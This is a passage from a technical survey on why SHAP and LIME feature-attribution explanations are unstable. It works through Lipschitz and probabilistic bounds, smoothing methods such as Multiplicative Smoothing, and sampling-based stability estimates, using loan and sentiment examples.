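$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\le 2\sqrt d\,L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

Conditional masking breaks the first step, because the replacement values then depend on the input, and this adds the extra term 2BM to L.

The bound is most useful for a model such as logistic regression. The logistic curve is never steeper than 1/4, so L is a quarter of the length of the coefficient vector. With four standardised features and a coefficient of 0.4 on each, that length is 0.8 and L is 0.2. The bound is then 2 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.8 times the distance between two applicants. If they are 0.05 apart, their scores for a feature differ by at most 0.04, so if income has a score of 0.15 for one applicant, its score for the other is at least 0.11.

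The same formula can be useless for a large network. With 30 features and the earlier five-layer network, whose upper bound for L was 1,024, the theorem allows the lists of scores for two inputs 0.01 apart to be up to 112 apart. But if the model's outputs are probabilities, every score lies between −1 and 1, so two lists of 30 scores can't be more than about 11 apart. In general, the theorem improves on this limit only for inputs less than 1/L apart, which is about 0.001 here.

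The bound is loose even when L is known exactly. A linear model with d features, each with coefficient b, has a Lipschitz constant of b√d, so the theorem allows the scores to change at a rate of up to 2db. But the SHAP score of a feature in a linear model is b times the feature's distance from its average or baseline value, so the scores change at a rate of only b. The bound is 8 times too large for four features and 60 times too large for 30.

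SHAP's local accuracy also gives a limit in the other direction. If the prediction changes, the sum of the scores must change by the same amount, and the smallest change that achieves this spreads the difference equally over all the features, which gives

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\ge\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\sqrt d}$$

If the prediction jumps by 0.7 between two neighbours and there are 30 features, the list of scores must move by at least 0.13. No amount of sampling or choice of background data can prevent this, so in such cases SHAP's instability comes from the model. But this lower bound is zero for pairs with equal predictions, and complaints about unstable explanations usually concern inputs whose predictions hardly differ.

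Lin and colleagues conclude that "attribution robustness in some sense reduces to model robustness" because changing the averaging rule doesn't improve the guarantee. The factor is 2√d for every method whose scores are linear combinations of the values v(S) and which keeps each feature's score between its smallest and largest contribution to any subset, so L is the only thing left to improve. But 2√d is a worst-case factor, and methods that share it may behave differently in practice. By a second measure in the same paper, the Banzhaf value, which gives every subset equal weight, is more robust than the Shapley value.

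This framework also covers LIME when it keeps or masks features. Without a penalty or a feature-selection step, LIME's scores are linear combinations of the same values, so they are again Lipschitz if the model is. Their Lipschitz constant depends on the kernel and other settings, and the paper gives no simple formula for it.

### From a guarantee to a probability

A global Lipschitz constant is a demanding requirement. It depends on the steepest place in the whole input space, even if no real input comes near it, and it is infinite for any model with a jump. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, replace it with a condition that the model only needs to meet for most pairs of inputs. A model is probabilistically Lipschitz, with constant L and radius r, if

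$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|\ \big|\ \|x-x'\|\le r\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha$$

Here x and x′ are independent draws from the data, and α is the share of nearby pairs that may break the rule. The same idea applied to scores gives astuteness:

$$A_{r,\lambda}=\mathbb{P}\bigl(\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|\le \lambda\,\|x-x'\|\ \big|\ \|x-x'\|\le r\bigr)$$

An astuteness of 0.9 means that 90 percent of nearby pairs have scores that differ by no more than λ times their distance.

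A step function shows the benefit of the probabilistic definition. Suppose a model with one feature jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.5, and the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Among pairs of inputs within r = 0.1 of each other, about 5.3 percent have one member on each side of the jump. The ordinary Lipschitz constant is infinite, but the model is probabilistically Lipschitz with α = 0.053 for any positive L. With one feature, the SHAP score is the prediction minus a constant, so its astuteness is 0.947 for any λ below 10. That may reassure a bank that wants to know how its explanations behave across all customers, but it doesn't help a customer next to the threshold, whose score can still jump by 1.

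For SHAP, Khan and colleagues prove that astuteness is at least 1 − β when λ = 2√d L, where β is at least as large as α. The proof follows the same steps as the deterministic one, with masked features set to zero. But the probability α describes pairs of real inputs, and SHAP also runs the model on masked ones, so they assume that the data distribution covers masked inputs as well. They argue that β approaches α when inputs containing an exact zero are very rare in the data.

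That condition does not seem to be enough. When estimating β, the proof counts a masked input as breaking the Lipschitz rule only if its unmasked original did. But a model can be smooth on the data and still jump on the masked inputs. The two-feature model from the previous section outputs 0 when x₁ is positive and x₂ is not, and 1 everywhere else. Suppose x₂ lies between 1 and 2 in all the data, while x₁ is positive half the time. The model outputs 1 for every real input, so α = 0, and exact zeros never occur.

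Masking x₂ with zero moves the input to where the model jumps. The scores are −1/2 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂ when x₁ is positive, and both are zero when x₁ is negative. The scores of any two inputs on opposite sides of x₁ = 0 therefore differ by 0.71, however close the inputs are. If r is large enough to include all pairs, half of them lie on opposite sides, so for small λ the astuteness is 1/2 instead of the guaranteed 1. The theorem also requires the model to be smooth on masked inputs. Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the same L everywhere, but their bound then depends on regions where no data exist.

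Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Lipschitzness and The Stable Rank for Comparing Explanation Models*, extend the idea to LIME, with less success. Their theorem uses

$$\lambda=L+\frac{2\sqrt{2n+L^2r^2}}{\delta}$$

where n is the number of data points and δ is the smallest distance between any two of them. With 1,000 points and δ = 0.01, λ is at least 8,944, even for a model that always gives the same output and whose LIME scores are therefore all zero. The proof also appears to bound the difference between the surrogates' predictions rather than the difference between their coefficients, which are what LIME reports. In any case, no such theorem could cover LIME's default treatment of tables, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, because its scores can jump at the edge of a bin.

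### Training smoother models

If roughness in the model causes instability, making the model smoother should reduce it. Lin and colleagues tested this most directly on a logistic regression with four features. They multiplied its coefficients by factors from 0.05 to 2, which multiplies L by the same factor, and compared SHAP scores across 2,500 pairs of original and altered inputs. The largest change in the scores per unit of distance rose in proportion to the factor, which is consistent with the theorem.

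For neural networks they used weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. It encourages a small L because smaller weights lower the usual upper bound. They trained networks with different amounts of weight decay on four datasets:

- The wine data contain 4,898 white wines with 11 measurements each, and the network predicts whether a wine's rating is above 6.
- MNIST contains handwritten digits.
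- CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes.
- Imagenette contains larger photographs, also in ten classes.

They then added random perturbations of fixed lengths to the test inputs and measured how much the scores changed. With more weight decay, the scores changed less on all four datasets.

The wine experiment is the easiest to interpret. The data has only 11 features, so every score could be computed exactly from all 2,048 subsets. With a fixed baseline there was no sampling noise, so weight decay must have reduced input sensitivity itself. The image results are harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10, SHAP scores were estimated from 10,000 random subsets, and they moved by roughly 0.09 to 0.13 whether the perturbation had a length of 0.1 or 2. A perturbation 20 times as large should have had a much bigger effect. With occlusion, which removes one patch of the image at a time and needs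 no sampling, the changes in scores grew about tenfold when the perturbation did. Sampling noise therefore probably dominated the SHAP figures, in which case weight decay mainly reduced the variation between reruns there.

Khan and colleagues controlled the Lipschitz constant more strictly. They trained a four-layer network and, after each update, shrank any weight matrix that exceeded a set limit. They compared a tight limit, a loose limit and no limit, using a gradient-based approximation of SHAP and two other explanation methods. With the tight limit, astuteness reached 1 at smaller values of λ than with the loose limit or none. But the tight limit also cost a lot of accuracy on the two image datasets:

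| Limit on the Lipschitz constant | Test accuracy on MNIST | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 49.7% |
| Loose | 96.9% | 49.1% |
| Tight | 80.9% | 32.8% |

The loose limit lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on either dataset, while the tight limit lowered it by about 17 points on both. These were small, simple networks, and even the unrestricted one got half of the CIFAR-10 images wrong, so the figures may not apply to stronger models. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, weight decay changed accuracy little on the wine data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, but large amounts of it made the Imagenette network worse.

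A more basic objection to measuring stability by the distance between scores is that this distance depends on the scale of the model's outputs. Halving all the outputs halves L, every score and the distance between any two explanations, but leaves the relative importance of the features unchanged. A strong constraint on the weights can have a similar effect by pulling all predictions towards the middle. Astuteness at a fixed λ can't distinguish this effect from a real improvement. Lin and colleagues partly answer the objection for weight decay. They also compared explanations by their correlation and by the ranking of the features, which shrinking all the scores would leave unchanged, and found similar improvements.

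### How well smoothness predicts stability

Khan and colleagues compared the minimum astuteness given by the theorem with the astuteness they observed. They estimated how often each of four kinds of model satisfied the Lipschitz condition at different values of L, converted this into a minimum astuteness, and measured the actual astuteness of the scores. The table gives the area under each curve of astuteness against λ, scaled so that the maximum is 1. The Orange Skin data are artificial, and the Telescope data come from simulated observations of gamma rays. The fourth model is a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that here draws a curved boundary.

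| Model | Orange Skin, predicted minimum | Orange Skin, observed for SHAP | Telescope, predicted minimum | Telescope, observed for SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.950 | 0.994 | 0.756 | 0.980 |
| Four-layer network | 0.480 | 0.969 | 0.610 | 0.955 |
| Two-layer network | 0.369 | 0.954 | 0.637 | 0.962 |
| SVM | 0.184 | 0.945 | 0.467 | 0.969 |

The observed value is always above the predicted minimum, as the theory requires, but often far above it. On Orange Skin, the predicted minimum falls from 0.950 for the linear model to 0.184 for the SVM, while the observed value falls only from 0.994 to 0.945. The four models still rank in the same order on both measures, which supports the theory. On Telescope, however, the SVM has the lowest predicted minimum but the second-highest observed value.

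The linear model's good result on Orange Skin also suggests that a model's explanations can be stable because it failed to learn the task. The correct class depends on the squares of four features, so a value of −2 has the same effect as a value of 2. A linear classifier can't learn such a pattern, so its output probably hardly varies, and this keeps its explanations stable.

Astuteness may be lower for close neighbours than the observed values, because Khan and colleagues set the radius r to the median distance between training points, so half of all pairs count as "nearby". Two loan applicants whose incomes differ by 0.8 percent are much closer than the median. At such a large radius, astuteness could be near 1 even if most pairs as close as these two had clearly different scores.

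If the model is the main cause of instability, both LIME and SHAP should become more stable on a smoother model. Khan and colleagues provide a partial test of this, using datasets and pretrained models from OpenXAI, a public benchmark for explanation methods. They used artificial data and records of home-equity loans (HELOC), criminal defendants (COMPAS) and adults' incomes (Adult). The figures are again areas under the astuteness curve, here for λ between 0.1 and 1.1. Higher figures mean more stable explanations.

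| Dataset | SHAP, neural network | LIME, neural network | SHAP, logistic regression | LIME, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.198 | 0.379 | 0.209 | 0.029 |
| HELOC | 0.130 | 0.506 | 0.177 | 0.045 |
| COMPAS | 0.276 | 0.515 | 0.160 | 0.352 |
| Adult | 0.085 | 0.206 | 0.114 | 0.042 |

With the neural networks, LIME is more stable than SHAP on all four datasets. With logistic regression, LIME is less stable than SHAP on every dataset except COMPAS. Switching from the neural network to logistic regression, which one would normally expect to be smoother, slightly improves SHAP's stability on three datasets but reduces LIME's on all four, by roughly 80 to 90 percent on three of them.

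This is hard to reconcile with the view that instability comes mainly from the model, but the test has weaknesses. The comparison does not include the models' Lipschitz constants, and a logistic regression with large coefficients can be steeper than a network. LIME's scores may also be larger on the logistic regressions, which would increase the distances between them. Which method appears more stable also depends partly on the measure, since the method that scores better on astuteness also scores better on OpenXAI's own stability measure, based on the largest relative change in the scores, in only five of the eight comparisons.

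Simpson and colleagues try to correct for differences in scale. They increase λ until every nearby pair satisfies the condition, divide the λ axis by that final value, and compute the area under the curve. They applied this "normalised astuteness" to networks with 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers. The 16-layer network did better than the 2-layer one for both LIME and SHAP on all three datasets, even though extra layers add factors to the usual upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, which might suggest that deeper networks have less stable explanations.

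The explanation method often mattered more than the depth. On MNIST, SHAP's scores ranged from 0.950 to 0.968 across the four depths, and LIME's from 0.675 to 0.754. On XOR, a toy problem in which the class depends on whether two features have the same sign, LIME was more stable at every depth. These results suggest that users can't judge which explanation method to trust, or how much, from a model's complexity. They don't refute the Lipschitz theorems, because depth is a poor substitute for a measured Lipschitz constant and the normalisation hides any increase that affects all pairs equally.

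The theorems also show only that a small L guarantees stable SHAP scores. Scores can be stable when L is large too. The bank's decision tree has an infinite Lipschitz constant, yet its two applicants receive identical scores when the reference customer has 8,000 dollars in the account. Unstable scores don't prove that the model is rough either, since LIME's scores can change at the edge of a bin or between two runs even when the model is smooth.

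Decision trees and forests are the hardest case for this view. Jumps in their outputs can make scores unstable, but the deterministic bound is infinite for them and the probabilistic bound guarantees nothing for inputs beside a jump. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used random forests for their tabular measurements, so the deterministic theorem doesn't apply to those results. The two training remedies don't apply to forests either, because they shrink a network's weights and a tree has no such weights. A bank that wants to keep its forest would have to smooth the model's outputs after training.

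## Smoothing a model's predictions to guarantee stable explanations

Anyone who can run a model can smooth its predictions without retraining it, by averaging its outputs over many randomly altered copies of the input. Suppose the bank adds normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 1,000 dollars, to each applicant's income and balance, and averages its decision tree's output over the noise. Both applicants keep a predicted risk of 0.9, because every step in their part of the tree is more than four standard deviations away. But the step at 50,200 dollars, which applies to customers with larger balances, becomes a slope. When SHAP keeps only the income, the first applicant's value falls from 0.9 to 0.61, and the second's rises from 0.2 to 0.49. Their income scores change from 0.50 and 0.15 to 0.35 and 0.30.

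The same method works for any model with outputs between 0 and 1, including a forest. Averaging over normal noise with standard deviation s gives the model a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.4/s, however rough it was before, so the theorem of Lin and colleagues applies to the averaged model. It guarantees that the two applicants' lists of scores are at most 0.45 apart, and the actual distance is 0.08. The drawback is that predictions change near the thresholds. A customer with 20,000 dollars in the account and an income of exactly 50,200 now has a predicted risk of 0.55 instead of 0.2.

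*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) calls Gaussian smoothing the standard remedy for networks whose gradients jump at kinks. Averaging over Gaussian noise can also provide a certificate, a proof that no small change to the input will alter the predicted class. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes the usual method, randomized smoothing, which finds a lower bound on the probability of the winning class under the noise and derives from it a radius within which the prediction cannot change.

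### Why Gaussian noise does not fit masking

Masking a whole feature is rarely a small change to the input. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a patch of 28 by 28 pixels in three colours contains 2,352 numbers. If each is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, blacking out the patch moves the image a distance of about 24. Smoothing with Gaussian noise of s = 0.5, which is already heavy, gives a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.8. The bound then allows the output to change by about 19, which is useless because a probability can change by at most 1.

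Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) raise a different objection in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*. They represent an explanation as a mask, a list with a 1 for each selected feature and a 0 for every other feature, and multiply the input by this mask. Smoothing by adding noise to the mask can turn a 0 into 0.3, so the model receives 30 percent of a value that should be hidden. Noise added to the input after masking cannot reveal the hidden value, but the problem of distance remains.

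### Multiplicative Smoothing

The alternative that Xue and his co-authors propose, Multiplicative Smoothing or MuS, drops features at random. Each feature survives with probability λ, and the smoothed prediction is the average over many such copies:

$$\tilde f(x)=\mathbb{E}_s\,f(x\odot s),\qquad \Pr(s_i=1)=\lambda$$

Here s is a random list of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies each entry of s by the matching input feature. Setting λ = 1 leaves the model unchanged, and a smaller λ smooths it more.

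The smoothed model is Lipschitz with respect to masking: its output changes by at most λ for each feature added or removed. To prove this, we apply the same random dropping to two masks that differ in one feature. With probability 1 − λ that feature is dropped, so the model receives identical inputs and returns identical outputs. With probability λ the feature is kept, and the outputs can differ by at most 1. The averages therefore differ by at most λ, or by at most kλ for masks that differ in k features. The proof doesn't require the original model to be continuous, so it covers decision trees and forests as well as neural networks. It also works if dropped features are set to a fixed baseline instead of zero, which a bank would prefer because an income of zero is itself informative.

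The guarantee applies to a selection of features, not to their scores. The user might keep the quarter of the features with the highest LIME or SHAP scores and mask the rest. Xue and colleagues call the selection consistent if the model still predicts the original class, and incrementally stable with radius r if unmasking any r or fewer of the other features does not change the prediction from the selection.

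Ordinary models often fail this test. In one of their examples, a Vision Transformer (a neural network that processes an image as a grid of patches) classified a photograph as a goldfish with a probability of 98.7 percent. Given only the quarter of the image that SHAP ranked highest, it still gave goldfish 95.9 percent. Adding one more patch reduced this to 30.2 percent and raised axolotl, a kind of salamander, from 1.6 to 55.1 percent. Checking every possible addition is infeasible, because with 16 of 64 patches selected, there are 2⁴⁸ ways to add others, about 280 trillion.

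The Lipschitz property replaces this search with a subtraction. Let p_A and p_B be the smoothed probabilities of the top two classes, given only the selected features. Adding r features can lower p_A by at most λr and raise p_B by at most λr. The top class therefore stays ahead as long as 2λr is less than the gap between them, which gives the certified radius

$$r=\frac{p_A-p_B}{2\lambda}$$

Suppose p_A = 0.70, p_B = 0.15 and λ = 1/8. The radius is 0.55/0.25 = 2.2, so adding any two patches cannot change the prediction. Adding three might, since they could in principle lower p_A to 0.325 and raise p_B to 0.525.

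A smaller λ gives a larger radius for the same gap, but it also gives the model less information. The table uses an image of 64 patches, 16 of them selected.

| λ | Patches left from the whole image, on average | Patches left from the selection, on average | Patches certified with a gap of 0.55 | Most patches that any gap can certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
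| 1/8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

At λ = 1/8 the model has to recognise the goldfish from about two patches out of 64. Few models would keep a gap of 0.55 under those conditions, so the last row is optimistic.

An exact average over independently dropped features would need 2⁶⁴ runs of the model. The proof also holds when features are not dropped independently, so Xue and colleagues use a scheme that needs far fewer runs. They give each feature a fixed offset between 0 and 1 and add the same random number to all the offsets, wrapping round at 1. A feature is kept if its result is at most λ. If the random number has only 64 possible values, there are only 64 masks, and at λ = 1/8 each feature is kept in exactly eight of them. Running the model on all 64 gives the smoothed prediction exactly.

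### How much MuS certified, and at what cost

Xue and colleagues tested MuS on ImageNet photographs with a Vision Transformer and ResNet50, an older convolutional network, and on the sentiment of tweets with the language model RoBERTa. They selected features with LIME, SHAP and two gradient-based methods. Although MuS can wrap any existing classifier, they first fine-tuned each model on randomly masked inputs, separately for every value of λ. The results therefore don't show how well a model performs with MuS without fine-tuning for missing features.

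According to a post on DebugML, a blog where the researchers summarise their work, about 20 percent of 2,000 images had selections that were both consistent and stable up to a radius of at least 1 percent of the image. This result is for the Vision Transformer at λ = 1/8, with the top quarter of SHAP scores selected. But each image has 64 patches, so 1 percent is only 0.64 of a patch, and a guarantee is meaningless until the radius reaches one whole patch, or 1.6 percent. The share of images with a usable guarantee is therefore at most about 20 percent, and probably lower.

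The certificates may be too cautious. When Xue and colleagues searched 250 images for additions that would change the prediction, the radius they found often covered up to half the image. The search could have missed such additions, but the wide gap between this radius and the certified one suggests that the worst case in the proof, where every added patch changes the model's output as much as possible, is rare. Certificates for removing unselected patches from the full image also had larger radii than those for adding patches to the selection, because the model receives more of the image and is more confident.

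SHAP tended to need the fewest features for a selection to be consistent and to stay stable when one feature was added or removed, and plain gradients tended to need the most. The researchers don't consider this ranking decisive, because many of the curves lay close together. In another comparison, the Vision Transformer's selections were stable to one added patch more often with MuS than with noise added to the pixels.

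Smoothing lowered accuracy for all three models, most of all for ResNet50. Xue and colleagues suspect that transformers, such as RoBERTa and the Vision Transformer, tolerate missing features better. They describe the overall loss as small, but two years later two of the three researchers co-wrote a paper that describes the trade-off between accuracy and smoothness as severe.

### Estimating stability by sampling

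*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) measures how often adding features to the selection leaves the prediction unchanged, instead of requiring that every addition do so. The stability rate at radius r is the probability that the prediction stays the same after a set of up to r features, chosen uniformly at random, is added to the selection. To estimate it, one draws N random additions, runs the model on each and calculates the fraction that leave the prediction unchanged. This requires no smoothing, no Lipschitz constant and no knowledge of the model's internals.

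By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With ε = δ = 0.1, the values in the experiments, this gives 150 runs of the model. With both at 0.05 it gives 738, and with both at 0.01 it gives 26,492. The number of runs doesn't depend on how many features the input has.

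DebugML shows a photograph for which LIME and SHAP selected visibly similar patches. Adding up to two random patches left the prediction unchanged 37 percent of the time for LIME's selection and 76 percent of the time for SHAP's. In tests on 2,000 images, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient methods, and all of them did better than a random selection. On 10,653 tweets, the differences between the methods were less clear.

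Jin and colleagues report that their certificates are stronger than those from MuS, which cannot extend beyond a radius of 1/(2λ), while a stability rate remains informative even after 100 of an image's 196 patches have been added. But the guarantees differ, because MuS counts only the inputs for which no addition can change the prediction, whereas the stability rate allows some additions to change it. Even their version for "hard" stability, which requires the prediction to stay the same in every sample, allows exceptions. With ε = δ = 0.1, it needs only 22 samples, and if all of them pass, we can be 90 percent confident that at most a tenth of the possible additions would change the prediction. If 49 of 196 patches are selected, as many as 14 of the remaining 147 could still change the prediction when added alone.

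The stability rate also depends very little on small additions. With 147 unselected patches, there are 147 ways to add one and 10,731 ways to add two, so an explanation that failed whenever one patch was added but remained stable whenever two were added would have a stability rate of 98.6 percent at radius 2. Jin and colleagues mention that the rate could instead be measured separately for each number of added features and the lowest value taken, which would expose such a case.

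They still consider milder smoothing useful, with λ of at least 0.5. They prove that it multiplies the gap between 1 and their lower bound on the stability rate by λ. For example, a bound of 0.6 becomes 0.7 at λ = 0.75, provided the smoothed output stays as far from the decision boundary as the original was. In their tests, mild smoothing generally raised the stability rate, most clearly for ResNet50 and the smaller ResNet18, and reduced the two transformers' accuracy only slightly. These tests used random selections of features, so they are better evidence about the models than about LIME or SHAP.

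Two papers from 2026 apply random subsets to the explanation itself. *EnsembleSHAP* proposes a provably robust attribution for classifiers that average their predictions over random subsets of features, as a model smoothed with MuS does. It leaves other models to future work. *Certified Circuits* smooths the procedure that selects the internal parts of a network that matter for a task, so that the selection provably stays the same after a limited number of edits to the data used to make it.

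### Smoothness for text

Words are discrete, so one can't change a sentence by an arbitrarily small amount. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, and one could add noise to those, but the result would usually match no word. With masking, the distance between two versions of a text is the number of words by which they differ. The Lipschitz constant under masking is then the most that the output can change when someone deletes or restores one word.

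For an ordinary classifier this constant can be close to 1, because one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Suppose a sentiment model gives these probabilities that a review is positive:

| Words kept | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.9 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "bad" | 0.1 |
| none | 0.5 |

Adding "not" back to "bad" raises the output by 0.8. Smoothing with λ = 1/2 limits any such change to 0.5, but the smoothed prediction for "not bad" is 0.475, the average of the four rows, so the review now counts as negative.

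A theorem by Jin and colleagues explains this by splitting the output into a sum of contributions from single words, pairs of words and larger groups. Smoothing multiplies the contribution of a group of k words by λᵏ, so in this example it halves the effect of each word alone but cuts the effect of the pair to a quarter. It therefore suppresses negation, idiom and anything else that depends on several words together. Fine-tuning on masked text may reduce the loss, but it can't restore words that the model never receives. On RoBERTa, MuS certificates were competitive with the sampled ones at small radii only when λ was 1/8, which leaves an average of two words from a 16-word tweet.

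Masking also gives a limited guarantee for replaced words. If two texts differ in one word, the smoothed model receives the same input from both whenever it drops that word, so its outputs differ by at most λ. If SHAP masks with the same blank, each SHAP score also changes by at most λ. For a word other than the replaced one, half of all orderings add it before the replaced word, and in those its contribution doesn't change. In the other half, its contribution changes by at most 2λ, so the average change is at most λ. At λ = 1/8, replacing one word changes a score by at most 0.125. But smoothing also makes the scores smaller. In a model that adds up the effects of single words, it multiplies every score by λ, so the scores are no steadier relative to their size.

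### What the certificates do not cover

A MuS certificate guarantees that a selection is sufficient to keep the prediction, but not that similar inputs will have similar selections. In a photograph of two goldfish, for example, the patches covering either fish might be enough to keep the prediction. The explanation could then select one fish in this photograph and the other fish in a nearly identical one without violating the guarantee.

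The bank's tree shows that MuS may do little to reduce input sensitivity. Suppose the bank smooths the tree with λ = 1/2 and replaces dropped features with the reference customer's values. The results for the two applicants are as follows.

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk, original tree | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Income and balance scores, original tree | 0.50 and 0.20 | 0.15 and 0.55 |
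| Predicted risk, smoothed tree | 0.65 | 0.475 |
| Income and balance scores, smoothed tree | 0.30 and 0.15 | 0.04 and 0.24 |

Income is still the main reason for the first applicant and balance for the second. Their predictions, which used to be equal, now differ, so if the bank refuses anyone with a risk above 0.5, it would refuse only the first. This happens because a quarter of the randomly masked copies keep the income and drop the balance, and on these inputs the tree jumps between the two applicants. The bound of λ per replaced feature holds, but it is the same for a difference of 400 dollars as for one of 40,000. Gaussian noise on incomes, which takes the size of the difference into account, brought the income scores to within 0.06 of each other. MuS therefore measures nearness in the wrong way for a table of numbers, though there is hardly any alternative for text.

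Smoothing also changes which model the scores describe. For "not bad", the SHAP score of "bad" is 0.05 under the original sentiment model and −0.09 under the smoothed one, so the word counts toward a positive prediction in the first model and against it in the second. A bank that smooths its model would also have to make its decisions with the smoothed version, or its explanations would describe a model it doesn't use. The sampling method of Jin and colleagues avoids this problem because it can test the original model, but it only measures how stable a selection is and doesn't improve it.

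The last drawback is computing time. If every smoothed prediction takes 64 runs of the model, a LIME explanation with 1,000 perturbations takes 64,000 runs. Drawing fewer masks at random saves time but makes the prediction noisy. With 32 random masks, the number Jin and colleagues used in their tests of mild smoothing, a smoothed probability can have a standard error of up to 0.09. This noise alone would make any explanation built on such predictions vary from run to run.

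## The view that sampling and settings cause the instability

The model stays the same from one run to the next, so it can't cause explanations to vary between runs. Smoothing the model therefore can't remove that variation.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) give an example in *S-LIME* (Stabilized-LIME, a different method from the 2022 s-LIME mentioned earlier). They trained a random forest of 500 trees on a breast-cancer dataset with 569 cases and 30 features, then ran LIME 100 times on one randomly chosen test case, with 1,000 perturbations per run. Each run listed the five most important features, and only three features appeared in all 100 lists.

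The software's default is 5,000 perturbations, so this test made LIME look somewhat noisier than it usually is. But *DLIME* used 5,000 and still found large differences. It ran LIME ten times on one patient from each of three medical datasets and measured the Jaccard distance between the lists of selected features. This distance is one minus the number of shared features divided by the number of features in either list, so two lists of five that share three features have a distance of 57 percent. The average distance was 9 to 18 percent for random forests and 39 to 58 percent for small neural networks. If rough models were the main cause, the forests should have had the larger distances. With only one patient per dataset, though, this is weak evidence about forests and networks in general.

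Comparing lists of features can also exaggerate the instability. In a further 20 runs on the breast-cancer forest, pairs of runs agreed on the most important feature only 61 percent of the time, but all 20 runs had the same top two features. Those two features probably had nearly equal scores, so a tiny sampling error could swap them.

### How default LIME creates its own jumps

The case against the explainer rests on its settings as well as on sampling noise. With default settings, LIME's scores for tabular data can jump at the edge of a bin, whatever the model. Garreau and von Luxburg derived the exact scores that default LIME approaches as the number of perturbations grows.

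1. LIME divides each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data.
2. For each perturbation, it picks a bin at random for every feature, then draws a value from a normal distribution cut off at the edges of that bin.
3. It records a 1 for each feature that landed in the same bin as the input and a 0 for each feature that did not.
4. It fits the surrogate to these ones and zeros, with weights that depend only on the number of zeros.

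The input's exact values play no part after the first step. A score therefore compares the input's bin with the other bins, and for a linear model with coefficient b it is

$$b\left(m_{\text{own}}-\frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{\text{other bins}}m\right)$$

where p is the number of bins and m is the average value that LIME draws in a bin. Take the model f(x) = x, with training data spread evenly from −10 to 10. The four bins have averages of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the formula gives these scores:

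| Input | LIME, four bins | LIME, five bins | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | −3.33 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 0.01 | 3.33 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 4.9 | 3.33 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 5.1 | 10 | 5 | 5.1 |

The first two inputs are 0.02 apart, and LIME's score changes by 6.67 between them, or 333 times the distance, although the model's Lipschitz constant is 1. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that crossing a bin edge could explain the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola observed.

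Moving from four bins to five removes the jump at zero, but it also gives the model's only feature a score of zero. When Garreau and von Luxburg made the same change for a linear model with ten features, all ten scores fell to nearly zero. Binning also makes a linear model's scores vary from run to run, because the surrogate's input includes which bin a value fell in but not where in the bin.

With LIME's default kernel width, an explanation is hardly local. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as ν = √(0.75d) for d features, and the weight of a perturbation that leaves the input's bin on k features as exp(−k/(2ν²)). Even a perturbation that leaves the bin on every feature therefore has a weight of 0.51.

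Changing the width can nevertheless reverse the sign of a score. Suppose a model has two features with two bins each. Being in the applicant's income bin lowers the average predicted risk by 0.1 among customers who share her balance bin, but raises it by 0.4 among the others. Her score for income is then

$$\frac{-0.1+0.4q}{1+q},\qquad q=e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}$$

The score is −0.04 with ν = 0.5 and 0.11 with the default of 1.22. The narrow kernel gives most weight to customers with balances like hers, while the wider one also gives weight to the rest. The sign can reverse like this only if features interact, because the width cancels out of the formula when the model adds up one function per feature. Garreau and von Luxburg found a sign change in practice for a smooth model trained on wine data.

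They also state that every score tends to zero as the width shrinks. This doesn't follow from their formula for linear models, in which the width has no effect. The scores probably shrink because LIME's default regression puts a small penalty on large coefficients. *OptiLIME* shows that at narrow widths the weighted errors are so small that this penalty dominates and flattens the surrogate, and it recommends removing the penalty.

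Decision trees produce another artifact. Suppose a model with two features outputs 1 inside one square of LIME's four-by-four grid and 0 everywhere else. For an input inside the square, both features score 0.32. For an input in the same column but a different row, the model is flat and outputs 0, yet the first feature still scores 0.23. This score is the same whether the input is one row away or three, because LIME counts how many bins differ and ignores how far apart they are. Like SHAP scores, default LIME scores can therefore depend on distant parts of the model. Garreau and von Luxburg expect this to matter less when there are many features, since inputs then line up with such regions less often.

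### When to stop sampling

If random sampling causes the disagreement, an obvious remedy is to draw more perturbations. S-LIME uses a statistical test at each step of LIME's feature selection to determine how many are enough.

LIME can select features with LASSO, a form of regression that adds features one at a time. At each step it adds the feature most correlated with whatever the surrogate has not yet accounted for. S-LIME compares the two leading candidates and estimates the probability that a fresh sample would reverse their order. If this probability, p, is below a chosen level α, S-LIME accepts the leader and moves on. Otherwise it increases the number of perturbations from n to

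$$n'=n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2$$

and starts again. Z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with the given probability. With α = 0.05, a p of 0.2 after 1,000 perturbations raises the number to about 3,800, and a p of 0.4 raises it to about 42,000. If two features are exactly equally important, no number is enough, so the user sets a maximum. Once S-LIME reaches the maximum, it accepts the order without testing it.

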